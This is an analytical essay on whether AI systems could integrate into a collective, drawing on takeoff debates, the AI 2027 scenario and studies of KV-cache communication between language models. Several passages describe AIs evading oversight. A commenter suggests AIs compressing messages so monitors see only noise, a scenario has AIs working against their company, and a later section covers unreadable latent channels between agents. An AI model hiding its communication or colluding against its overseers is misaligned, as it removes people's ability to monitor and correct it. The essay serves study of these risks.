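Kaj Sotala, who had written about coalescing brains five years earlier, looked for a middle position in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala 2017). It begins with the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument that most of what looks like individual human ability comes from society. Without inherited tools and knowledge, thirty people would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. By this reasoning, an AI as intelligent as one person would achieve little alone and would do best by trading with everyone else.

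J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on AI, had reached the same conclusion with an economic argument. He argued that while one AI works on improving itself, the rest of the economy is also inventing better software, so the AI should concentrate on whatever it does best and buy the rest. Hall still thought takeoff could be fast once enough AIs were in contact. In one of his scenarios, an AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

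AIs in such an economy would have a strong reason to deal with each other. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a job that seems to take another such AI an hour would seem to take a human six weeks. The AIs might trade mostly with people at first and eventually trade almost entirely among themselves.

Hall also expected ideas to spread among networked AIs far faster than their economy could grow. He wrote that a "cultural revolution" could overtake the whole community "in minutes on a worldwide scale", even at the communication rates of his time. So the community might take ten years to become powerful and then change its aims in an afternoon. Anyone who measured only its size would see gradual growth and could miss the more important change in its aims.

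Vinding thought tacit knowledge would slow all this down, meaning skills that nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. Sotala answered that AI was getting good at recognising patterns and that businesses would install sensors to give it the data it needed, which resembled Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point about local knowledge. Google's data centres, for example, had already become 15% more power-efficient with AI control.

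A commenter on Sotala's essay pointed out that manufacturing and transport would still be slow, which probably rules out a takeoff in minutes or days. Another commenter, the AI researcher Vadim Kosoy, doubted that society is as hard to beat as Vinding assumed. Kosoy argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, partly because of limited bandwidth and the difficulty of coordinating, so a single AI could conceivably be more intelligent than all of humanity.

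Sotala concluded that whether a collective takeoff would look different from a takeoff by one AI depends on how long the community takes to grow. In a later chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), Sotala argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world completely. If so, people could lose control to a community of AIs that had never become one agent.

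### How a collective might change

In his 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*, AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what a collective of general AIs would be like. He expected such collectives to arise even if nobody planned them, because a company that trained one AGI would make many copies to get more work done and would put them in contact so they could share what they learned.

Ngo compared a collective with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. The single AGI's parts would fit together better because one training process would have shaped them all. For the same reason, he thought a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But the single AGI's parts would also be hard to rearrange, while a collective could redesign its rules for sharing information, much as people find it easier to improve their institutions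 than their brains.

This flexibility could make integration quicker. A human company has to retrain its staff when it reorganises, while a collective of AIs could send every member a new communication protocol overnight. Improvements might still be rare, in which case the collective would stay much the same for months and then change all at once.

Ngo thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI, because its members might have different goals, although competition among them could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He also suggested that people could limit the bandwidth between members to make their communication easier to understand. A commenter objected that AIs would respond by compressing their messages, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

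The same commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, and proposed testing whether two sets of computers would both still pursue goals effectively if every cable between them were cut. Two copies of an AGI would pass easily, even if they had been acting as one agent a second earlier, so the test shows whether the parts could be separate agents, not whether they currently are.

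### Would people see it coming?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economic growth, has argued that people will have time to react. He accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans do. But he thinks this ability will increase in small steps and vary among AIs, so control over the world should become concentrated gradually. People would notice the harms before they became extreme, and could pull back if the harm was too great.

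Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world while AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans. If so, nobody has to work out how to handle perfectly coordinated AIs while humans are still in charge. Like Hanson, he expects law and trade to keep the peace among agents with different values.

One reader replied that a gradual rise in coordination can still end with the AIs acting as a single agent. That is true, but it is consistent with Barnett's point, which is about how much warning there would be before that happened.

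People might have little warning before AIs integrate. If AIs think 50 times faster than people, a transition that takes them a year of thinking will take about a week of calendar time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with a rapid succession of decisions that would be hard to reverse. The signs of integration could also be hard to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities individual models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. It is presumably even harder to measure how well thousands of models coordinate.

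### A threshold model

Barnett also assumes that if coordination gets easier gradually, AIs will unite gradually. A simple model, similar to those sociologists use for riots and fashions, shows when this is true.

Suppose many AIs can each join a group that shares information and makes joint decisions. The yearly cost of membership differs between AIs and is spread evenly from zero to a maximum, C, which falls as coordination gets easier. Membership is worth a units a year regardless of the group's size, plus (100 − a) × s units, where s is the share of all AIs that have joined. An AI joins if membership is worth more than it costs.

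The share of AIs whose costs are low enough is (a + (100 − a)s) / C. The group stops growing when this equals s, which gives

s = a / (a + C − 100)

as long as C is at least 100. Once C falls to 100, every AI joins.

| Highest cost of joining (C) | Share joined if a = 100 | Share joined if a = 10 | Share joined if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 150 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 120 | 83% | 33% | 5% |
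| 110 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 102 | 98% | 83% | 33% |
| 101 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When a is 100, the value of membership doesn't depend on who else has joined, and the group grows steadily, as Barnett expects. When a is 1, almost all the value comes from other members. If C starts at 200 and falls by 10% a year, the group stays below a tenth of all AIs for more than five and a half years. The rest join within the next eleven months, and the last half join in about five weeks. Growth in the model is continuous throughout, but it would seem sudden to anyone counting members.

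Some benefits of integration probably depend on other members. A shared format for internal states is useless to the only AI that has it. But larger groups can be harder to run. In the earlier example based on Coase, each additional task cost a company more to organise than the last, so halving internal costs only doubled the company's size. Whether integration is gradual therefore depends on whether new members mainly add value or work.

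The model leaves out delays and assumes the AIs decide for themselves whether to join, though at first their owners would have to agree. It also suggests monitoring the cost of joining, which would give years of warning even while almost no AIs had joined.

### Integration in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* gives a more specific timetable. In March 2027, a fictional American company gives its latest model a way to reason and remember in internal states instead of text, and some copies of the model share memory banks. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. It then trains the copies in teams on research problems that a thousand of them must solve together.

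By September, there are 300,000 copies of a stronger model. In November, 400,000 copies of the next model share a global memory and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". The change from a large workforce to something close to a unified agent takes about eight months.

The American and Chinese AIs take longer to combine. They reach an understanding in early 2028, but they agree on a joint successor only in 2029, and their countries then have to replace the chips. By that time the American AIs think so fast that they experience a century in six months. The delay comes from the need to verify the successor, manufacture the hardware and get permission from both governments, not from limited bandwidth.

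The 300,000 copies work at about 50 times human speed, which makes them equivalent to some 15 million people, but research goes only about 50 times faster than it would without AI. The copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and a better connection between them would not fix that.

In the scenario, safety researchers find signs that the AIs are working against the company, and someone leaks their memo to the press. In one of the two endings, a committee still votes 6–4 to keep using the system because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Barnett may be right that the danger would be visible early, but people would also have to be willing to stop.

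*AI 2027* describes a scenario its authors found plausible, without testing whether it would happen. They set it around roughly the single most likely date, but their median estimates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2025, they moved their median forecast for a superhuman programmer later by about a year and a half but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. This revision changes when takeoff might begin but has little bearing on how long copies would then take to integrate.

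AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario now gives the leading American company two domestic rivals, each only a month behind, a change that matters more for integration. A month's lead could still be decisive, since a month would bring about four years of ordinary progress if research were going 50 times faster. But if no company pulled away, there would be more AIs with different goals, and copying alone could not unite them.

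### What the current pace shows

There is recent evidence that AI development has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published figures for the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed loss as a measure that all developers could use. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

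METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that the best model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

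Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the factor ranges from 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, and that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of data.

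Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the capability of openly available models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as that of the best openly available models overall. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss.

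For takeoff, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the acceleration could be the beginning of the feedback that Yudkowsky described. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a large, one-time improvement.

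A similar dispute concerns the cause of Anthropic's faster progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, but had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused this. Each company may have accelerated once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

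If so, recent history fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI took the lead after its speedup, and Anthropic caught up about a year later. But a year's delay, which did little harm at the pace of 2024, would leave a company too far behind to catch up at the pace of *AI 2027*.

None of these figures measures integration. A loss score measures how well one model predicts text, so it would be the same whether that model's copies shared everything or never communicated. It also doesn't show whether AIs from different companies could use each other's internal states, or whether they would agree on goals if they could. Faster progress might make these things possible sooner, but the loss data don't indicate when.

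### Four delays

Predictions about how quickly AIs could integrate often combine four delays that have different causes.

Two AIs need a shared format before they can exchange anything richer than text. Copies of one model already have one, because their internal states have the same layout and meaning. AIs with different designs would need some kind of translator, and someone would have to train and test it. If many AIs adopted a common standard, as Sotala and Valpola proposed for brains, this work would happen once and later connections would be quick.

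Moving the data is the only delay that depends directly on bandwidth, and it is often the shortest. Even a large model's weights can cross an ordinary internet connection in hours.

Once data arrives, the receiver has to put it to use. A copy that receives a stored internal state may be able to do this in a fraction of a second. Combining what two AIs have learned over a year could require more training, followed by tests to make sure neither has lost any skills.

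Copies that serve the same person may have nothing to negotiate, while AIs with different goals would have to merge them, which involves bargaining and verification.

The following figures are invented, but they show how much the total can vary.

| Delay | AIs from two companies | The same AIs with a standard interface | Copies with the same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an interface | 60 days | None | None |
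| Moving the data | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Absorbing the data | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Agreeing on goals | 90 days | 90 days | None |
| Total | About 160 days | About 100 days | About 10 days |

A connection a thousand times faster would save less than an hour in each column. The AIs could save more by doing several things at once, such as negotiating while engineers build the interface. Thinking faster could also save time, but only on the steps that consist of thinking. If one side insists on watching the other's behaviour for six months before giving up control of its data centres, faster thinking won't shorten that period.

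## Can AI models read each other's internal states?

The obvious alternative to text for AIs to exchange is the KV cache, the keys and values that a language model stores for each token it has read or written. Since 2025, researchers have passed caches between small, openly available models in many ways. The receiver usually answers more accurately than it would alone, and faster than if it had waited for text. But with some of the best-known methods, the receiver does about as well with a cache that the sender made for a different question.

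### Passing a cache between copies of one model

When a model generates a token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is by comparing that token's key with a list of numbers called a query. It accesses earlier tokens only through their stored keys and values, so it can use entries that another copy of the model computed as easily as its own.

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang et al., 2026) describes a way for one copy of a model to read another's internal state. Suppose copy A has read a question and written some reasoning, totaling 1,000 tokens, while copy B has read only its own 200-token instructions. In every layer, the software places A's keys and values after B's. B then has 1,200 entries per layer and continues writing from there.

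The software also has to correct the positions. Many models mark a token's position in the text by rotating its key through an angle that grows with that position. A's first token has the rotation for position 1, but it is now at position 201. The software rotates each of A's keys by the angle for another 200 positions. Values aren't rotated, so it copies them unchanged.

The result is close but not identical to what B would have computed by reading A's 1,000 tokens as text, because B's instructions would have influenced every entry B computed after them, whereas A's entries reflect A's instructions. Jin and colleagues assume this difference is small. If it were, caches and text should have produced similar scores, but caches scored higher in their tests. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, answered 61.3% of questions about very long documents correctly through caches and 51.6%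 through text. When they mixed 25 irrelevant sentences into a record of mathematical reasoning, accuracy fell to 40% with text but only to 77% with caches. Either the difference matters more than they assume or the two setups differed in some other way, in which case the gap wouldn't show that caches carry more information.

### New information or saved work

Sending a cache that the receiver could have rebuilt from text only saves work. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models that communicated by text. The sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the receiver took 32 milliseconds to read its 332-token input. Models read many tokens in parallel but write them one at a time, so for short inputs nearly all the time saved comes from not writing the message.

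If only the sender has read a document, the receiver may learn more from the sender's cache than from a short summary. But if the receiver is a copy of the same model, it could learn as much by reading the document, so the cache would only save time.

A cache from a different model can add information even if both models have read the same text, because the sender's weights hold different knowledge. That knowledge affects how the sender represents the question, and the receiver can't reproduce that representation without the sender's weights.

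### LatentMAS: teams that don't write to each other

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system of several copies of one model in which only the last copy writes text. Normally, a model converts the output of its final layer into a token, which becomes its next input. LatentMAS instead multiplies that output by a matrix that converts it into the format of an input, and feeds it straight back in. Each copy takes up to 80 of these steps, which Zou and colleagues call latent thoughts, and then passes its whole cache to the next copy. In one arrangement, four copies act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver.

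Zou and colleagues calculate that one latent thought in Qwen3-8B could express as much as about 377 tokens, under an assumption about how models encode concepts. They also prove that receiving another copy's cache is equivalent to receiving its outputs directly as input, so any gain in accuracy over text must come from the latent thoughts, not from transferring the cache.

On nine benchmarks, the four-role teams scored 14.6% higher on average than a single copy, but only 2.8% higher than the same teams using text. They were about four times as fast as the text teams. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on a programming test rose from 81.1% with text to 86.5%, but with Qwen3-4B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.8% to 88.2%. Some gains are small in absolute terms. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems a year, so a 3.3-point improvement is one more correct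 answer.

### Translating between different models

Two different models may have different numbers of layers and different sizes of key, and even caches of the same shape use different numbers for the same content. Fu and colleagues trained a neural network to translate between them. Their method, Cache-to-Cache or C2C, works as follows:

1. Both models read the same question. If they divide it into tokens differently, the software matches tokens that cover the same characters.
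2. The software pairs the last layer of one model with the last layer of the other, then the second-to-last layers, and so on.
3. For each pair of layers, the translator takes the entries from both caches and computes an adjustment. A learned switch determines whether that layer gets one.
4. The software adds the adjustments to the receiver's own cache, and the receiver writes its answer.

Training changes only the translator, which learned from 500,000 sample conversations to help the receiver predict the right response. The translator has 478 million weights, nearly as many as the smaller of the two models it was built for.

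In that pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B was the sender and Qwen3-0.6B was the receiver. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, the receiver scored 39.2% alone, 44.0% with a text message and 52.6% with C2C, while the sender scored 45.6%. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the receiver scored 35.5% alone, 41.0% with text and 42.9% with C2C. Answering took 445 milliseconds with C2C and 1,596 with text.

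Fu and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, which scored 50.6% on OpenBookQA and 42.2% on MMLU-Redux. Using a second model with different knowledge added two points on one test and less than one on the other, so most of the improvement did not depend on having a second model.

### What happens when the receiver gets the wrong message

A more direct test is to give the receiver a cache that the sender computed for a different question. This cache has the same format and sender as the correct one, so if accuracy stays the same, the receiver was not using the cache's content.

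*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) did this with both C2C and LatentMAS. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, C2C raised the receiver's accuracy from 39.1% to 54.5% with the right message and to 54.1% with the wrong one. In five such comparisons, the swap never changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Replacing a 0.6-billion-weight sender with larger ones, up to 8 billion, raised the senders' own accuracy by about 30 points but the receiver's by only 3.5.

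A wrong message can help because the translator learns during training to adjust the receiver's cache in ways that suit multiple-choice questions in general. Wu and colleagues found that averaging the results of several unrelated messages kept 93% to 96% of C2C's accuracy.

LatentMAS has no trained translator, but similar results hold. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found that blanking the sender's cache lowered the receiver's score on a set of medical exam questions by 14.7 points, while substituting the cache from another question lowered it by 0.4. Presumably blank entries disrupt the receiver, whereas well-formed entries don't, even when they come from the wrong question. For Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues showed that having the right cache added less than the 2.8-point advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported.

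Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* On a set of harder mathematics problems, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points. Of those, 8.3 remained when the model received the wrong message, and the other 6.7 depended on the right one. On GSM8K, receiving any message lowered the same model's score by 6.2 points, while receiving the right one raised it by 5.2, for a net loss of 1 point. With Qwen3-8B, both effects reversed. The GSM8K tests used 100 questions or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a net change near zero can still result from two larger effects that nearly cancel.

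In all these tests, the receiver could read the question and might have solved it alone. Cheng and colleagues also built a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender reads a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver has to work out which name goes with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 1,500 times out of 1,500 with the right cache, and about 24% of the time, as expected from guessing, when the sender's list was irrelevant. With a cache from another example, it usually gave the answer that fitted that example's list, so it was clearly reading the cache. The cache could not have done better than text on this task, because the receiver also got every question right when it had the list as text. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the sender's facts when they gave the same kind of test to C2C's published translator.

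Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *See What I See, Know What I Think* by deleting parts of the cache that one copy of Qwen3-4B sent to another. They divided the cache into 288 groups of keys and values. A receiver that could also read the GSM8K problem scored 88.3% with just 10 groups, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When the receiver had only the cache, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups. More bandwidth therefore does little for a receiver that already has the information.

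*Draft-KV* suggests that C2C may have failed because it sends the entries for the question, which the sender computes before trying to answer. Wu and colleagues instead had the sender write a draft answer and sent the draft's entries. Their translator, 348 times smaller than C2C's, first learned to reproduce text from the sender's entries and then to use them to answer questions. With Qwen3-8B as sender, the draft's entries raised the MMLU-Redux score of a receiver with half a billion weights from 37.5% to 78.0%. The same draft sent as text gave 72.1%, and the wrong message gave 36.4%. In a test with a smaller sender, sending the question's entries instead of the draft's removed almost all the benefit of having the right message.

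But writing a draft takes time, so Draft-KV loses much of the speed advantage of caches. The sender, which is the larger model, also scored 75.0% alone, so the small model was mostly passing on the sender's answers. On ARC-Challenge, though, the small model corrected about a quarter of the sender's mistakes.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports equally clear effects in diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers replaced a fact in the sender's input, the receiver changed its answer 89% of the time.

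| Method and task | No message | Right message | Wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2C, science questions that both models read (Wu and colleagues) | 39.1% | 54.5% | 54.1% |
| Draft-KV, the same models and questions (Wu and colleagues) | 39.1% | 55.4% | 38.2% |
| LatentMAS, a list that only the sender reads (Cheng and colleagues) | 2% (blank cache) | 100% | 11% |
| Small diffusion model, synthetic task (*Hidden Messages*) | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
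| Larger diffusion model, looking up a fact in a table (*Hidden Messages*) | 9.8% | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy with the right message, but the receiver learned something about the question from the sender only in the second row.

### When each model holds part of the evidence

Agents that work together often have different information, and C2C can't handle this because it needs both models to read the same text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) removed this requirement by having the translator condense the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary. The paper tested this on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The sender and receiver, both copies of Qwen3-0.6B, each got five of the ten paragraphs, including one of the two needed to answer the question.

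The receiver gave exactly the right answer 14.5% of the time with its own five paragraphs, 20.5% with a text message of up to 200 tokens, and 25.3% with the condensed cache. It began answering after 48 milliseconds with the cache and 410 milliseconds with text. A receiver that read all ten paragraphs itself scored only 16.8%, so access to the evidence can't explain why the cache did better than that. The translator had trained on about 70,000 HotpotQA examples and may have learned how to phrase answers so that they counted as correct, while the text version had no such training.

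*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful message depends on what the receiver already knows. Its translator condenses both models' caches and combines them into one small memory. It then adjusts each position in the receiver's cache separately, using the parts of that memory relevant to that position. The researchers tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five tasks with divided evidence. The translator's average score was 52.4, compared with 49.8 for an extended version of the condensed-cache method and 48.9 for text, though text did better on one task. The whole process was 6.8 times as fast as text.

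The choice of sender hardly mattered when Liu and colleagues paired Qwen and Gemma. A Qwen receiver averaged 51.2 with another Qwen as sender and 51.3 with Gemma, while a Gemma receiver averaged 43.2 with another Gemma and 43.0 with Qwen. This could mean that translation between families loses almost nothing, or that much of the benefit came from training the translator on the tasks, as with C2C. Swapping the messages would help distinguish between these explanations.

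Chen and colleagues call their approach dense latent communication. Their translator removes the position rotations from the sender's keys, pairs layers at similar relative depths, converts each group of keys and values with its own small network, and then applies the receiver's rotations. They train it for 30,000 steps to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, then for 2,000 more to help the receiver answer. When the receiver could see the question only through the cache, the method beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks. It also worked from a Mistral model to a Qwen model on the three tasks it had been trained on.

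### Message size and what to leave out

In Qwen3-8B, the cache entries for one token take up 144 kibibytes. If three agents read 120,000 tokens between them and send their full caches, the receiver has to receive nearly 18 gigabytes, although the same text would fit in about a quarter of a megabyte. The receiver also loses the benefit of dividing up the reading, because its context has to hold all 120,000 tokens.

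*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which the receiver first sends its question to the other agents. Each sender then measures which parts of its documents the question's tokens attend to most, and sends only those. On 50 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 55.3% when the senders sent a quarter of the tokens, compared with 40.7% when they sent text reports. The median time fell from 612 seconds to 192. Three other model families improved by 7 to 21 points.

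Rossi and colleagues' method, CacheBack, sends one list of numbers per selected token instead of the full cache entries, which are about 18 times larger, and the receiver computes the keys and values itself. For tokens from the source documents, the sender could transmit plain token numbers, which Rossi and colleagues estimate would make messages another 75 times smaller. Apart from any latent thoughts, the message is a set of quotations that an ordinary text channel could carry. The gain over text therefore seems to come mainly from choosing good quotations quickly instead of writing a report.

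### Can models share caches without training?

Khare found that some different models can share caches with no translator. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches happen to have the same shape, such as the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions, which both have 36 layers. The method, CacheFuse, takes a weighted average of the two caches:

fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

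With θ at 0.5, the 8B model's cache raised the 4B model's score on OpenBookQA from 78.0% to 86.6%. A text hint raised it to 83.8%, and the 8B model alone scored 85.0%. The first token appeared after about 0.12 seconds instead of 1.3, but the complete answer still took 2.5 seconds, down from 3.7. The headline scores use whichever θ worked best on each benchmark, which slightly overstates the method's performance. Anyone who has the 8B model running could also ask it directly, since it is almost as accurate and starts answering sooner.

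Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, state that reusing caches across models repeatedly fails without training. In their test, the sender reads a full Wikipedia passage and the receiver reads a copy with the answer removed. When both were copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the receiver scored 18% on its own. When it kept its own cache and also had access to the sender's, it scored 55.5% without training and 69.5% with slight adjustments to its own weights, about the same as reading the full passage. With GPT-Neo-1.3B as the sender, the receiver scored 1% without training and at most 8% with it.

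Deng and colleagues also replaced each of the receiver's correct keys with the closest match from 6,000 keys that the receiver had computed for other texts. The substitutes closely resembled the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the same direction), yet the score fell to zero.

Keys are fragile because tokens compete for a model's attention. Suppose the right token's key scores 6 against the current query and a wrong token's key scores 4. The model converts these scores into weights with an exponential formula, which gives the right token 88% of the attention. If a small error in the right token's key lowers its score from 6 to 3, its share drops to 27% and the model mostly uses the wrong token.

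Khare's results largely agree with this. Completely replacing the receiver's cache brought three of the four pairings down to guessing or far below their normal scores, and the 0.6B receiver did best when only about a fifth of the mixture came from the sender. CacheFuse mostly works by keeping enough of the receiver's own cache. Its receivers could also read the question themselves, whereas Deng and colleagues tested whether a fact the receiver lacked could be transferred. The exception is the 4B model, which scored 83.5% on ARC-Challenge using only the 8B model's cache. Some models from one developer are evidently similar enough for one to read another's cache directly. The 8B model scored 39.2% using only the 4B model's cache, so even this pair isn't fully interchangeable.

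Replacing the receiver's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) with the sender's did work without training, because activations don't go straight into a competition between tokens. But Deng and colleagues told the software which words and which layer to overwrite, and real agents wouldn't know this. The method also failed between models from different families.

### Do different networks converge on the same representations?

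Millidge's idea that a simple translation could connect any two minds depends on how similarly separate networks represent the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, because they are all modelling the same reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Two networks can represent concepts with different numbers and still have the same pattern of distances between those concepts. For example, both might place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "tax", even if every coordinate differs. They are like two maps of a city, one with north at the top and the other with east, where a fixed rule can convert positions on one map to positions on the other.

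*Draft-KV* provides some of the best evidence for convergence. Its translator only multiplies the sender's keys and values by matrices, yet it let a Llama model with 3 billion weights help a small Qwen model, which scored 64.7% on MMLU-Redux with the right messages and 35.9% with the wrong ones. Such a simple translator should have failed if the two models organised information in unrelated ways. Deng and colleagues also mention StateBridge, a method that aligns the last layers of different models using a kind of rotation, with no training.

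Their failure with GPT-Neo is evidence on the other side, but GPT-Neo dates from 2021 and is weak by current standards. The hypothesis predicts that weak models have less in common with other models, so a test with two strong models from different families would be more informative. Their results within one family are harder to dismiss. An adapter that worked when the sender's cache had a similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's was useless when the similarity fell to 0.9933. Fu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B's caches, once translated, covered only part of the range that Qwen3-0.6B's own caches occupy, which suggests that each model represents some things the other doesn't.

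Different networks therefore seem to develop representations similar enough to translate easily. Translation is still necessary because similar representations can differ in small details that determine which token receives the most attention.

Building an interface now takes fewer resources. For models that read the same text, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu trained a 39-megabyte translator in about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. Both it and a 13-megabyte version outperformed C2C's 956-megabyte translator. The connected models are tiny compared with the leading ones, but 4.5 hours is far less than the 60 days in the earlier invented example.

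The number of translators could still be a problem. Ten models that all send caches to each other would need 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair. If every model instead converted its states to and from a common format, 20 would be enough. Deng and colleagues tested a version of this in which each model publishes its cache once and reads the others' caches through a single adapter, but it worked only among nearly identical models. Nobody has yet shown that strong models from different companies can use a shared format like the one Sotala and Valpola imagined for brains.

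### Use outside the laboratory

Deng et al. and Liu et al. both report that deployed teams of agents communicate only in text. Companies do store caches and reuse them when many requests begin with the same text, but this only saves the same model from processing that text again. A company could be using latent communication internally without saying so. Outside users of the leading commercial models couldn't set it up themselves, because they don't have access to those models' caches and weights.

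A cache is millions of unlabelled numbers, so people can't read it as they would a text message. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers want models to keep reasoning in language that people can follow. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, researchers have mostly settled on a compromise in which agents use internal states for intermediate steps and text for answers and justifications that people need to check. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that turns latent thoughts into readable text, but the text may omit information that the next copy will use.

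## Can one AI's learning be copied into another?

A KV cache covers only one input. A model's weights hold what it learned in training, and they are easy to copy. An engineer can overwrite one system's weights with another's, which gives the first system everything the second has learned but erases what the first had learned itself. To pool the experience of many AIs, someone has to combine the changes that learning has made to each one's weights.

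### Hinton's argument and Huszár's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital networks can share what they learn very efficiently. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that the idea came to him while he was thinking about how to make computing more energy-efficient.

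People can't average their brains, because each brain's connections suit only that brain. *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, Stellar Moments' summary of a Hinton lecture, reports Hinton's estimate that a sentence conveys about 100 bits. Networks that average their weights exchange roughly as many bits as they have connections, which could be a billion or more. At 13 bits per second, a person would have to talk nonstop for nearly two and a half years to convey a billion bits.

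Hinton made the same argument in Cambridge (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*). Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, replied on his blog that easy copying doesn't by itself make digital networks superior, because it also matters how much a network learns from each interaction with the world. If a brain learned 10,000 times as much from each experience as an artificial network did, 10,000 copies of the network would have to pool their learning to keep up with one person.

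Some of Hinton's own remarks support Huszár's objection. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said that the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. A person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, so the brain has to learn from far less experience and may use a different method. The objection is a good argument against the claim that AI must overtake people. It is less relevant to whether AIs can share what they learn, since slow learners can still pool their results.

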